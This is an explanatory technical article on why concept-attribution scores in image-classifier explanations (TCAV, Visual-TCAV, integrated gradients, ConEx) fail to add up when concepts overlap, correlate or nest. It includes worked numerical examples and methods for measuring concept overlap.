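# Why concept attributions do not add up: overlapping, correlated and nested concepts in neural-network explanations

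## What a concept score is, and what adding scores would mean

Concept-based explanation describes why a neural network gave a particular output in terms of properties and things that a person can name, such as "striped", "wheel" or "car". It is part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make trained models understandable to the people who use them. Most of its methods are for image classifiers, which take a photograph and return a number for each class on a fixed list. A concept score is a number that represents how much one concept matters to a prediction or to a class. A score for a single prediction is also called a concept attribution.

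Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a car "cab", and a tool computes a score of 0.5 for the concept "car" and 0.3 for the concept "wheel" (the numbers are invented). Adding the scores does not show that the two concepts together account for 0.8 of the prediction, because concepts can overlap, correlate or contain one another. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) give this warning, using the same pair of concepts, in *Visual-TCAV*, which presents a method that produces such scores.

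### Layers, channels, cells and logits

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the previous layer, forms weighted sums of them with weights set during training, and applies a simple function to each sum. The most common such function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative values with zero. A layer's outputs for a given image are called its activations.

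A convolutional network, the type of classifier that matters most here, runs the same pattern detectors at every position in the image. Each detector produces a grid of activations, called a channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) pictures a layer's activations as a cube, with two axes for image position and one for the channel. A cell is one channel at one location, so a layer with 14 × 14 locations and 512 channels has 100,352 cells. The grids usually get coarser with depth. In a small network that De Santis and colleagues trained for testing, the last three convolutional layers have 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7 locations. In a 7 × 7 grid, a whole wheel may fall within one or two locations.

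The network computes one raw number, called a logit, for each class. A final step converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Most of the methods discussed below work on the logit because the probability of "cab" also changes when the logit of "minivan" does.

We can cut such a network in two at any layer. The first part turns an image into activations, and the second turns those activations into logits. We can then treat the activations as the input and ask how the "cab" logit depends on them.

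### A concept as a direction

A layer's activations for one image are a list of numbers, which define a point in a space with one dimension for each cell in the layer. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed representing a concept as a direction in that space. The analyst collects positive examples, such as photographs of striped objects, and negative examples, usually random photographs, and runs both sets through the network up to the chosen layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets by comparing a weighted sum of each image's activations with a threshold. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points towards the positive examples.

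The method needs little data. For some of their concepts, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures from an image search engine. De Santis and colleagues skip the classifier and subtract the average activations of the negative examples from those of the positive ones. Linear classifiers rarely separate the two sets perfectly, though. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) puts their usual accuracy at 80 to 95%.

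The analyst normally builds each CAV separately, which matters when adding scores. For "wheel", the analyst contrasts example photographs with random ones, without reference to "car". If most of the wheel photographs also show bodywork and a road, the direction labelled "wheel" can point partly towards bodywork and road.

### The TCAV score was never a share

Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs together with a score, TCAV (Testing with CAVs), which became a standard point of reference for later methods. Write $h_k(a)$ for the logit of class $k$ as a function of the layer's activations $a$, and $v_C$ for the CAV of concept $C$, scaled to length one. The sensitivity of the class to the concept, for one image $x$ with activations $a(x)$, is the slope of the logit in the direction of the CAV:

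$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v_C$$

A positive value means that a tiny step from the image's activations towards the concept would raise the logit. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this holds, where $X_k$ is the set of those images:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

If a step towards "striped" raises the "zebra" logit in 180 of 200 zebra photographs, the score is 0.9. This is a share of images, but people easily misread it as a share of the prediction. If a step towards "car" raises the "cab" logit in all 200 photographs of cabs, and a step towards "wheel" does too, both concepts score 1 and the sum is 2. Only the sign of the slope counts, so both scores stay the same even if the slope for "car" is a hundred times steeper than the slope for "wheel".

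The score also differs from a share because a concept that contributes nothing is not expected to score 0. Kim and colleagues compute the score repeatedly, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. A concept with no bearing on the class should therefore score near 0.5, and ten such concepts would add up to about 5. A score of 0 means that a step towards the concept did not raise the logit in any image tested, which is not the same as no contribution.

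De Santis and colleagues saw the scores bunch together. They trained five networks to tell cucumbers, taxis and zebras apart, on datasets in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the images carried a small coloured tag with a letter for the class. They then tested each network on images with the wrong tag. A fall in accuracy means that the network relies on the tag more than on the object. For the networks that had seen tags in training, TCAV scores were high for both tags and objects, although the accuracies showed that these networks differed a good deal in how much they relied on one versus the other. Kim and colleagues had run a similar experiment with written captions and found that TCAV scores closely matched the ground truth, so the bunching does not occur everywhere. De Santis and colleagues were also promoting a competing method, but the formula alone shows that bunching can occur.

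Kim and colleagues remark that one could use the size of the sensitivities instead of their sign. This recovers the information about steepness, but the sensitivities still don't add up to the logit. The sensitivities to "car" and "wheel" sum to the slope along $v_{\text{car}} + v_{\text{wheel}}$, which is a rate of change at one point. A prediction is a value, and dividing it into parts requires choosing a baseline to measure it from.

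### Baselines and completeness

That starting point is called the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, motivate it by noting that when people blame a cause, they compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. For an image classifier, the paper suggests a completely black image as the baseline. For activations inside the network, De Santis and colleagues use a baseline with every cell set to zero.

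Completeness is the property that attributions sum to the difference between the output for the input at hand and the output for the baseline. With $A_j$ for the attribution to component $j$ (a pixel, or a cell), $x$ for the input and $x'$ for the baseline:

$$\sum_j A_j = F(x) - F(x')$$

If the "cab" logit is 12 for the photograph and 2 for the baseline, complete attributions sum to 10. Completeness comes from the economics of cost sharing, where participants split the bill for a joint project, and *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) also calls it efficiency. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. An attribution of 3 is then 3 of the 10 units to be explained, and an attribution of −1 is one unit of evidence against the class.

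Slopes at the input do not have this property. Sundararajan and colleagues give a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so a method that multiplies slope by input credits $x$ with nothing, even though $x$ is the only thing that could have moved the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the slopes met on the way:

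$$A_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, $x$ now receives the full 1. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since integrating the slopes along a path gives the change in output between its ends. A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, so the sum is slightly off. De Santis and colleagues use 300 steps, which they expect to keep the error within about 5%.

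Complete attributions can still differ, because their total depends on the baseline and can be divided in more than one way. Some analysts use a distribution of baseline images, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that the attributions then sum to the output minus the average baseline output. To show how the division can vary, Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The output rises by 1. Integrated gradients assigns all of this increase to the input that equals 1, while a method that averages over the orders in which the inputs could change assigns half to each. Both methods are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective.

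### Cells can sum while concepts do not

De Santis and colleagues apply integrated gradients to a layer's activations, which gives every cell an attribution. For any layer, these attributions sum to the class's logit minus the baseline's logit. Concept scores built on those cells do not necessarily sum to the same total.

A concept score of this type is a weighted sum over cells. Each cell $j$ has an attribution $A_j$ and, for each concept $C$, a weight $w_{C,j}$ between 0 and 1 for how far the cell belongs to the concept (De Santis and colleagues derive it from the CAV and a map of where the concept appears). Adding the scores of all the listed concepts gives

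$$\sum_C \sum_j w_{C,j} A_j = \sum_j \Big(\sum_C w_{C,j}\Big) A_j$$

The concept scores add up to the total for every possible set of attributions only if the weights at each cell sum to exactly 1 across the concepts. If "car" and "wheel" each give a cell a weight of 0.8, that cell is counted 1.6 times, while a background cell that neither concept covers is not counted at all. These two errors can cancel, so concept scores that match the total on one image are no evidence that the method divides predictions correctly.

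Concept scores are additive if they sum to the quantity being explained, apart from a stated remainder for whatever the listed concepts leave out. Some methods achieve this, either by splitting the activations into concept parts or by removing concepts together and dividing the total effect among them. *Visual-TCAV* does not aim for additivity, and De Santis and colleagues list its lack of a completeness guarantee over a user's chosen concepts as a limitation.

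A single score from such a method can still be informative. In one of their examples, a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the "dalmatian" logit on their scale. This does not mean that less than half was left for all other concepts, because a score for "fur" might draw on the same cells.

### How two concepts can be related

Two concepts may overlap in the image, share channels, or occur together in the data, or one may contain the other, as a whole contains its parts or a kind its subkinds. These relations often coincide, but they affect scores differently.

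A golf ball's dimples and its spherical shape occupy the same part of an image, so any heatmap that covers one covers the other. De Santis and colleagues note that the two can still have quite different attributions, because different channels may respond to different patterns in the same location. Two concepts use the same cell only if they share both the location and the channel, so overlap in the image alone does not mean double counting.

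Concepts often share channels. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, argue that concepts must use combinations of channels because a layer usually has far fewer channels than the number of concepts a network may need to interpret a complex scene. When they trained classifiers to recognise concepts from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, accuracy for most categories of concept levelled off only once the classifiers used about 50 channels. Concepts that share a channel need not resemble each other. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in the classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They also found a layer with a dedicated car detector, followed by a layer that spreads the car signal over neurons that mainly detect dogs.

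Kim and colleagues found that "arms" was more important to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried, presumably because photographs of dumbbells often show someone holding one. Co-occurrence in the data can also distort the CAV itself. Nicolson and colleagues call concepts entangled when the direction for one also responds to examples of the other, as when a CAV labelled "striped" also encodes "red". The score for "striped" then includes some of the effect of "red" without the analyst knowing.

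A wheel is part of a car, and Olah and colleagues traced this relation in the weights of InceptionV1. Its car detector responds to wheels in the lower part of its input region and to car windows in the upper part, so evidence that appears as "wheel" in one layer contributes to "car" in a later one. Cell attributions are complete at each layer separately, meaning that each layer's attributions account for the whole logit. Adding a "wheel" score from an early layer to a "car" score from a late one can therefore count the same evidence twice, even if the attributions within each layer don't overlap.

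A subkind, unlike a part, does not occupy a smaller region than the broader concept. The pixels that show a Siberian husky are the same pixels that show a dog, and every photograph of a husky is also an example of "dog". InceptionV1 has to distinguish about a hundred breeds, and Olah and colleagues report many neurons for features of dogs in general. Subkinds of the same kind are also close to one another. Kim and colleagues mention that the CAVs for brown hair and black hair are often far from perpendicular.

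"Car" and "wheel" are related in at least three of these ways. The wheel lies inside the region of the car, it is a part of the car, and few photographs of cars lack one. Whether the two concepts also share channels depends on the network and the layer, so it can't be inferred from the words alone.

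## Computing two overlapping scores and finding the double count

Comparing the weights that a scoring method uses for "car" and "wheel" shows whether the two concepts draw on the same channels. Visual-TCAV, the method of De Santis and colleagues, is a convenient example because its score is a plain weighted sum that one can check by hand. The calculation first divides a class's logit among the cells of a layer, without using any concept. The double count arises in the other part of the calculation, which works out how far each cell belongs to a concept without considering the class or any other concept.

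### From example photographs to a concept map

Write $a_{\ell m}$ for the activation of channel $m$ at location $\ell$, in a layer with $L$ locations. The CAV of concept $C$, here the average activations of the positive examples minus those of the negative ones, has one entry per cell. It doesn't matter where in the frame the example photographs happened to show the concept, so the method averages the CAV over all locations and keeps one number per channel:

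$$p_{C,m} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell}\left(\bar a^{+}_{\ell m} - \bar a^{-}_{\ell m}\right)$$

De Santis and colleagues call this list of numbers the pooled CAV. A large positive entry means the channel responds more strongly to photographs of the concept than to the negative examples, and a negative entry means the opposite. The estimate needs few photographs. For "striped" and "steeple", attributions computed from 30 example photographs were within 0.01, on average, of those computed from the full sets of 120 and 75.

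The pooled CAV then serves as a detector. At each location of a new image, the method multiplies the activations by the pooled CAV, adds up the products and replaces negative results with zero:

$$M_C(\ell) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m p_{C,m}\, a_{\ell m}\Big)$$

The result is a concept map, a coarse heatmap of where the layer's activations match the concept. Its raw values have no natural scale, so the method needs to know what a strong match looks like for this concept. It computes a map for every positive example and summarises each map by its contraharmonic mean, which is the sum of the squared values divided by the sum of the values. This mean favours the bright parts of a map: for the values 0, 0, 0 and 4, the ordinary mean is 1 and the contraharmonic mean is 4. The median over the positive examples becomes an upper bound $u_C$, and the same calculation on the negative examples gives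 a lower bound $l_C$. The normalised map is

$$\hat M_C(\ell) = \min\left(1, \max\left(0, \frac{M_C(\ell) - l_C}{u_C - l_C}\right)\right)$$

Fixed bounds stop concepts that are absent from an image from receiving attribution. A simpler method, stretching each map between its own lowest and highest value, would give an absent concept high values somewhere in the image. De Santis and colleagues measured this on images with and without small coloured tags. On images without the tag marked "C", the stretched maps averaged 0.44, compared with 0.003 for maps with fixed bounds. Fixed bounds do not separate two concepts that are both present, since each concept has its own bounds and both maps can reach 1 at the same location.

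### From a logit to attributions for cells

The other half of the calculation applies integrated gradients to the layer's activations. Because the baseline is zero, the attribution $A_{\ell m}$ of a cell is its activation multiplied by the average slope of the logit along the path. A cell with zero activation for this image therefore has zero attribution, whatever its weight for a concept.

Completeness fixes the total of these attributions but not each cell's share. The straight line from baseline to input gives complete attributions, but so does any other path, according to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025). Sundararajan and colleagues made uniqueness claims for integrated gradients, but later work found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* identifies sets of conditions that only this method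 satisfies. One set combines a continuity requirement with a fixed rule for dividing products of inputs.

That rule matters when a class depends on two patterns appearing together. Suppose a "cab" logit contains the product of a wheel channel and a bodywork channel. Integrated gradients gives each channel half of the product. A path that switches on the wheel channel first would give the whole product to the bodywork channel, because the product stays at zero until bodywork appears. The cell attributions therefore depend on the choice of path even before any concept enters the calculation.

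The baseline is also a choice, and De Santis and colleagues tested how much it affects the attributions. They replaced the zeros with average activations from random photographs, and then with random noise, for five concept-class pairs in three networks. The concept attributions changed by 0.009 to 0.027 on average, depending on the network and the baseline, and the ranking of images by attribution hardly changed. Each pair involved only one concept, though, so the test can't show whether the baseline changes the relative attributions of two concepts in one image.

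### What the normalisation does to the logit

Raw attributions are on the scale of the logit, which is hard to read, so the method rescales them. For a network with more than two classes, it first sets every negative attribution to zero. It then looks at how far each class's logit rose above its baseline value, $D_k = h_k(a) - h_k(0)$, and places these rises on a scale from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest:

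$$d_k = \frac{D_k - \min_{k'} D_{k'}}{\max_{k'} D_{k'} - \min_{k'} D_{k'}}$$

Finally, it scales the positive attributions for class $k$ so that they sum to $d_k$:

$$\hat A_{\ell m} = d_k\,\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(A_{\ell m})}{\sum_{\ell', m'} \mathrm{ReLU}(A_{\ell' m'})}$$

Suppose the logit rises by 10 for "cab" and by 7 for "minivan", and the largest fall for any class is 5. The totals are then 1 for "cab" and 12/15, or 0.8, for "minivan". A score of 0.4 for "wheel" would be two fifths of the total for "cab" but half of the total for "minivan". The total for "minivan" also depends on the class with the largest fall, which may be unrelated to the image, such as "teapot".

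Visual-TCAV's scores also depart from the logit because it discards negative attributions, whether or not concepts overlap. Suppose the rise of 10 for "cab" consists of 15 units of positive attribution and 5 units of negative attribution. After rescaling, the 15 positive units make up the whole total of 1. A concept that covers cells with 6 positive and 4 negative units accounts for 2 of the 10 units by which the logit rose, a share of 0.2, but Visual-TCAV gives it 6/15, or 0.4. Even if each cell belonged to exactly one concept, the scores would add up to the evidence in favour of the class rather than to the logit, which is the balance of evidence for and against.

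De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that using only positive attributions is a limitation. For networks that choose between two classes, they compute the score for one class from positive attributions and the score for the other from negative attributions.

### The weighted sum

One ingredient is still missing, a weight for each channel. The method takes the pooled CAV, sets its negative entries to zero and stretches the rest to run from 0 to 1. Call the result $q_{C,m}$. The channel that best matches the concept gets a weight of 1, and weaker matches get less. The concept attribution is then

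$$\mathrm{Attr}_{C,k} = \sum_{\ell} \hat M_C(\ell) \sum_m q_{C,m}\, \hat A_{\ell m}$$

The channel weights pick out the concept's patterns, and the map restricts the sum to places where the concept appears. The stretching depends only on the concept's own strongest channel, so when one channel stands out, the others add little, but when the pooled CAV is flat, many channels count at nearly full weight. A vaguer concept can therefore score higher. De Santis and colleagues saw a mild case of this when they mixed 30 random photographs into a set of 30 examples. The attribution rose slightly, which they explain by background attributions entering the score.

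### Where the extra attribution comes from

The formula makes it possible to put a number on the warning that these scores need not add up. The weight that a concept gives to a cell is the product of its map value and its channel weight:

$$w_{C,\ell m} = \hat M_C(\ell)\, q_{C,m}$$

Let $W_{\ell m}$ be the sum of the weights that all listed concepts give to a cell. The scores together then miss the total by

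$$\sum_C \mathrm{Attr}_{C,k} - \sum_{\ell, m} \hat A_{\ell m} = \sum_{\ell, m} (W_{\ell m} - 1)\, \hat A_{\ell m}$$

The error is certain to vanish only if $W$ is 1 at every cell that carries attribution. Visual-TCAV does not enforce this. It scales each map and each set of channel weights against the concept's own examples, so the weights for "wheel" are the same whether or not "car" is on the list. This is useful for testing a single concept, but it also means that a concept entered twice, once as "wheel" and once as "tyre" with the same photographs, gets the full score both times. The scores therefore fail to add up because of the weights. The underlying attributions sum correctly, to the logit difference before the normalisation and to $d_k$ after it.

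An invented example with two locations and three channels is enough to show the errors. Location A shows a wheel and location B shows the car's body. The normalised attributions to the "cab" class are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 for the three channels at A, and 0.05, 0.40 and 0.10 at B, and they sum to 1.00. The concept "wheel" has channel weights of 1, 0.4 and 0, and its map is 1 at A and 0.1 at B. The concept "car" has channel weights of 0.6, 1 and 0, and its map is 0.8 at A and 1 at B.

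For "wheel", location A contributes 1 × (0.30 + 0.4 × 0.10) = 0.34 and location B contributes 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.4 × 0.40) = 0.021, so the score is 0.361. For "car", A contributes 0.8 × (0.6 × 0.30 + 0.10) = 0.224 and B contributes 1 × (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.40) = 0.43, so the score is 0.654. The two scores sum to 1.015.

| Cell | Attribution | Weight for "wheel" | Weight for "car" | Sum of weights | Amount counted | Error |
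|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, channel 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.48 | 0.444 | +0.144 |
| A, channel 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.120 | +0.020 |
| A, channel 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.050 |
| B, channel 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.035 | −0.015 |
| B, channel 2 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.416 | +0.016 |
| B, channel 3 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.100 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | | 1.015 | +0.015 |

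The scores for "car" and "wheel" add up to almost the whole prediction only because two errors nearly cancel. The sum counts 0.18 too much at three cells and 0.165 too little at the other three. Most of the excess comes from the first channel at location A, where the wheel is. The "wheel" score includes all of that cell's attribution, and the "car" score includes almost half of it again. A reader who saw only the two scores would miss the third channel, which holds 0.15 of the attribution and belongs to neither concept. It might respond to the road, or to something that has no name.

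Suppose the two concepts use separate channels, with channel weights of 1, 0 and 0 for "wheel" and 0, 1 and 0 for "car", and the maps stay the same. (In the real method the maps would change too, because they come from the same pooled CAV.) "Wheel" then scores 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.305, and "car" scores 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.48. The maps still overlap heavily at location A, but no cell has a combined weight above 1, so the calculation counts nothing twice. The scores sum to 0.785, and the remaining 0.215 is attribution that neither concept covers.

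Separating the places has the same effect as separating the channels. With the original channel weights, and maps that confine "wheel" to A and "car" to B, the scores are 0.34 and 0.43, and again no weight exceeds 1. A weight can exceed 1 only if the concepts overlap in both place and channel. Similar heatmaps are therefore a reason to compare the channel weights, but are not enough to show a double count. Published figures seldom include those weights.

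An analyst can report a shortfall as a remainder "not covered by the listed concepts", but can't do the same with an excess, because the remainder at that cell would be negative. The analyst could instead divide the weights by their sum wherever the sum exceeds 1. In the example, this lowers "wheel" from 0.361 to 0.256 and "car" from 0.654 to 0.579, and leaves a remainder of 0.165. The numbers then add up to 1, but the score for "wheel" now depends on whether "car" is on the list, and nothing in the network requires the two to share a cell in proportion to their weights. Methods that split the activations into concept parts require the same choice at an earlier stage.

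### The same fault in related methods

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same product of a concept map, channel weights and cell attributions. It takes the attributions from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer. It also builds each CAV from segments cut out of images, whereas De Santis and colleagues use whole photographs. Using segments keeps some of the background out of the CAV, but a segment of a car still contains its wheels.

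The method finds concepts automatically. A language model proposes visual attributes for each class, and an image-segmentation model checks how often each one appears and how much of the object the attributes cover. Neither check detects duplicates. The proposals for the red-winged blackbird included "black beak" and "black pointed beak", which would cover much the same cells if both passed.

To make one heatmap for a class, Elisha and colleagues add up the maps of all its concepts, each weighted by how much the class's probability falls when they blank out the concept's region. They clip the result to prevent overflow where concepts overlap. This is reasonable for a heatmap, which is mainly used to rank pixels, and their maps did better than those of all eight established methods they compared in tests that reveal or delete pixels in order of importance. But clipping the total does not determine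 how to divide it among the concepts. They compute each concept's importance to a class from the separate maps before clipping, so the score can still count shared evidence in full for each concept.

An older score has the same fault in a different form. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, project integrated gradients onto a CAV, and they point out that the result does not satisfy completeness. For the last layer of a network with two classes, and a baseline at which the network is undecided, they derive a short formula:

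$$\mathrm{ICS}_C = \cos^2\theta_C \,\,(P - 0.5)$$

Here $P$ is the predicted probability and $\theta_C$ is the angle between the CAV and the direction of the output weights. Suppose $P$ is 0.9, a rise of 0.40, and two CAVs each lie at 30 degrees to that direction. The squared cosine of 30 degrees is 0.75, so each concept scores 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30. Together they score 0.60, which is more than the whole rise. If the two CAVs were perpendicular to each other, their squared cosines would sum to at most 1, and the scores could not total more than the rise. The cause is again overlap, but here the concepts share a direction instead of a set of weighted cells.

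### Whether scores that do not sum are worth having

Scores that cannot be summed are useless for breaking a prediction into parts, which is what an attribution is supposed to do. But analysts often have a narrower question, such as whether a network relies on an object or on a marking that happens to accompany it. They can still use these scores to answer it, as long as the more important concept has the larger score.

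The tagged-image experiment by De Santis and colleagues tests this, because accuracy on wrongly tagged images shows whether a network relies more on the object or on the tag. The tags were a purple "Z" for zebras, a magenta "T" for taxis and a cyan "C" for cucumbers, and they varied in size and position. In the test set, 200 images per class carried the wrong tag, with "Z" on the taxis, "T" on the cucumbers and "C" on the zebras. De Santis and colleagues computed attributions for objects and tags on these images in each network's sixth and last convolutional layer.

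Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training images grew, and it fell fastest for cucumbers. The networks misclassified most of them as taxis because of the "T". The attributions for "cucumber" and for the "T" tag closely followed this pattern. The score for "zebra" rose and fell with accuracy on zebras, and the score for the "C" tag moved the opposite way. TCAV also showed that the network trained without tags was sensitive to objects and insensitive to tags. But it gave the "C" tag almost the same score for the networks trained with 25%, 75% and 100% of images tagged, even though their accuracy on zebras with that tag differed.

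Unexpectedly, the network trained only on tagged images classified any image without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra, whether or not it had a "Z". On untagged images its accuracy was 36.2%, about what it would get by answering "zebra" every time. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" tag an attribution near zero, but it cannot show what the network did use. If a "C" or a "T" lowers the "zebra" logit, the method discards the resulting negative attribution. If the logit is high by default, that effect is part of the baseline, which the attributions leave out.

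Schrouff and colleagues found a similar contrast between TCAV and their own score in a simpler setting. They trained a network to tell vertical from horizontal bars, in images where colour was independent of orientation, and it made no errors on the test images. Colour was nevertheless significant under TCAV in two of the network's three layers. Their own score was close to zero for colour, and for orientation it was about 50% for vertical bars and −50% for horizontal ones. Each group was arguing for its own method, but both reached the same conclusion with different networks and formulas.

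A tag and an object are easy to separate because a cyan square with a letter has little in common with a zebra. The choice of negative examples made them even easier to separate. For each tag, the negatives were pictures of the three objects with the other two tags, so the CAV had no reason to include the objects. The experiment had no pair like "taxi" and "wheel", where one concept lies inside the other. Its ground truth was also an accuracy, which ranks two concepts by importance but does not measure what share of the logit belongs to each. Scores inflated by shared cells could therefore have passed the test as long as their order was right.

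De Santis and colleagues then tested larger networks on 49 concept-class pairs. At every location, they gradually subtracted the amount by which the activations' component along the pooled CAV exceeded its average in the negative examples, and watched the logit fall. In ResNet50V2, a standard image classifier, the logit averaged 14.2 during the deletion for the concepts with the highest attribution in their class, 18.4 for the second-highest and 18.9 for the third. The order of attributions matched the order of effects completely in three of the four networks and mostly in the fourth, InceptionV3.

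This supports the ranking, with two reservations. First, the deletion uses the same pooled CAV as the score, so if a CAV labelled "wheel" points partly towards bodywork, the test also removes bodywork and confirms the inflated score. Second, De Santis and colleagues removed one concept at a time. When two concepts share evidence, each deletion removes the shared evidence too, so both concepts look as important as their scores indicate.

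Schrouff and colleagues asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would label each of 40 images "zebra". One group also saw each image's scores for six concepts, including "striped", "four legged" and "horse shape", which overlap because they occupy much the same pixels on a zebra. The scores did not sum to the network's prediction, but this group predicted its answer correctly 82% of the time, compared with 69% for participants without explanations. A third group saw only the average scores for the class and was correct 65% of the time, no better than participants without explanations. The scores for individual images helped mainly with images that the network classified correctly or that people found hard to label. For the 11 images that the network got wrong, accuracy rose only from 68% to 74%, a difference that could be due to chance.

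## Measuring how far concepts overlap

The scores for "striped" and "horse shape" may be useful even if the two concepts overlap, but comparing or adding the scores requires knowing how much the concepts overlap. Five checks can measure this, starting with the example photographs and moving towards the network's activations. Each check can miss an overlap that another would find.

### Correlation of the labels

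The cheapest check doesn't involve the network. The analyst labels every example photograph, positive and negative, for both concepts and computes the correlation between the labels. If $p_C$ and $p_D$ are the shares of photographs that show concepts $C$ and $D$, and $p_{CD}$ is the share that show both, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{p_{CD} - p_C\, p_D}{\sqrt{p_C(1-p_C)\,p_D(1-p_D)}}$$

The correlation between two concepts is 0 if they occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if neither ever appears without the other. For example, if 27 of the 30 positive examples for "wheel" show a car, and so do 3 of the 30 negative examples, the correlation between "wheel" and "car" is 0.8. A classifier that detected only cars would then separate the positive examples from the negative ones with 90% accuracy. Concept activation vectors (CAVs) usually have accuracies in this range, so high accuracy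 does not show that a CAV represents wheels.

Public datasets contain many such pairs. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, 2023) examines 11,788 bird photographs labelled with attributes such as the colour of each body part. Of the 5,095 attribute pairs it compares, 119 have a correlation above 0.6. For example, birds with yellow underparts tend to have a yellow belly.

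A low correlation does not rule out nesting. If 500 of 1,000 photographs show dogs and 10 of those dogs are huskies, the correlation between "dog" and "husky" is only 0.10, although every husky is a dog. It therefore helps to also report the share of each concept's photographs that show the other concept. Here, 100% of the husky photographs show a dog, and 2% of the dog photographs show a husky. Labels for whole photographs don't show where the concepts appear or whether the network has learned to tell them apart.

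### Overlap of the concept maps

The usual measure of overlap between two regions is intersection over union (IoU), the number of locations in both regions divided by the number in at least one. To apply it to concept maps, the analyst picks a threshold and treats the locations where each map exceeds it as that concept's region. An IoU of 1 means the regions coincide, and 0 means they share no locations.

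IoU understates the overlap between a part and its whole. If "car" covers 60 locations and "wheel" covers 6 of those, the IoU is 0.1, although the wheel lies entirely inside the car. Dividing the intersection by the size of the smaller region instead gives 1. Both results also depend on the threshold, and on a 7 × 7 grid a single location can change them a lot. To avoid the threshold, one can add up the smaller of the two map values at each location and divide by the sum of the larger values. For the invented maps of "wheel" (1 and 0.1) and "car" (0.8 and 1), this gives 0.9/2, or 0.45.

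This check cannot detect whether the concepts use different channels, in which case even heavily overlapping maps cause no double count.

### Shared channels

To compare channels, the analyst can divide each concept's channel weights by their sum, so that every channel has a share of the concept, and then add up the smaller of the two shares for each channel:

$$s(C, D) = \sum_m \min\left(\frac{q_{C,m}}{\sum_{m'} q_{C,m'}},\ \frac{q_{D,m}}{\sum_{m'} q_{D,m'}}\right)$$

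The overlap score is 0 if the concepts share no channels and 1 if they divide their weight among the channels in the same way. For example, channel weights of 1, 0.4 and 0 for "wheel" and 0.6, 1 and 0 for "car" give a score of 0.66. Fong and Vedaldi also measure a channel's contribution to a concept as its share of the total weight.

Shared channel weight describes the pair of concepts in general. The maps and the cell attributions also affect whether it inflates the scores for a particular image and class.

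Early research on this question looked for channels that stood for a single concept. *Network Dissection* (2017) compared every channel of a network with every concept in Broden, a dataset in which people marked the pixels belonging to each concept. The method keeps the top 0.5% of a channel's activations, enlarges the resulting map to the image's size, and computes its IoU with the marked region over the whole dataset. It counts the channel as a detector for the concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

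An IoU cut-off of 0.04 is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the cut-off has no stated justification, and that even in the network rated most interpretable, only a small fraction of channels passed it. The method also does not test whether the network uses the channel for that concept.

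A list of such detectors can also hide overlap. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), a channel may pass the cut-off for several concepts but receives only the label with the highest IoU. A channel labelled "wheel" may therefore also have passed the cut-off for "car". Concepts missing from Broden can't appear on the list.

Fong and Vedaldi used the same dataset to compare the best single channel with a weighted combination of all channels in a layer. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well at outlining the concept for 75.7% of concepts, and at detecting whether it was present for 88.1%. Most exceptions involved concepts with few training examples or very small objects. Outlining worked best with about 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

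They also counted how often the same channel was the best one for different concepts. In AlexNet's first layer, about 15% of channels were the best choice for at least 20 concepts in the outlining task. A good deal of sharing was inevitable, because each concept must have a best channel and the test had 10.7 concepts per channel. A channel in the last layer is a clearer example. It responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which suggests that the network represents something these animals have in common.

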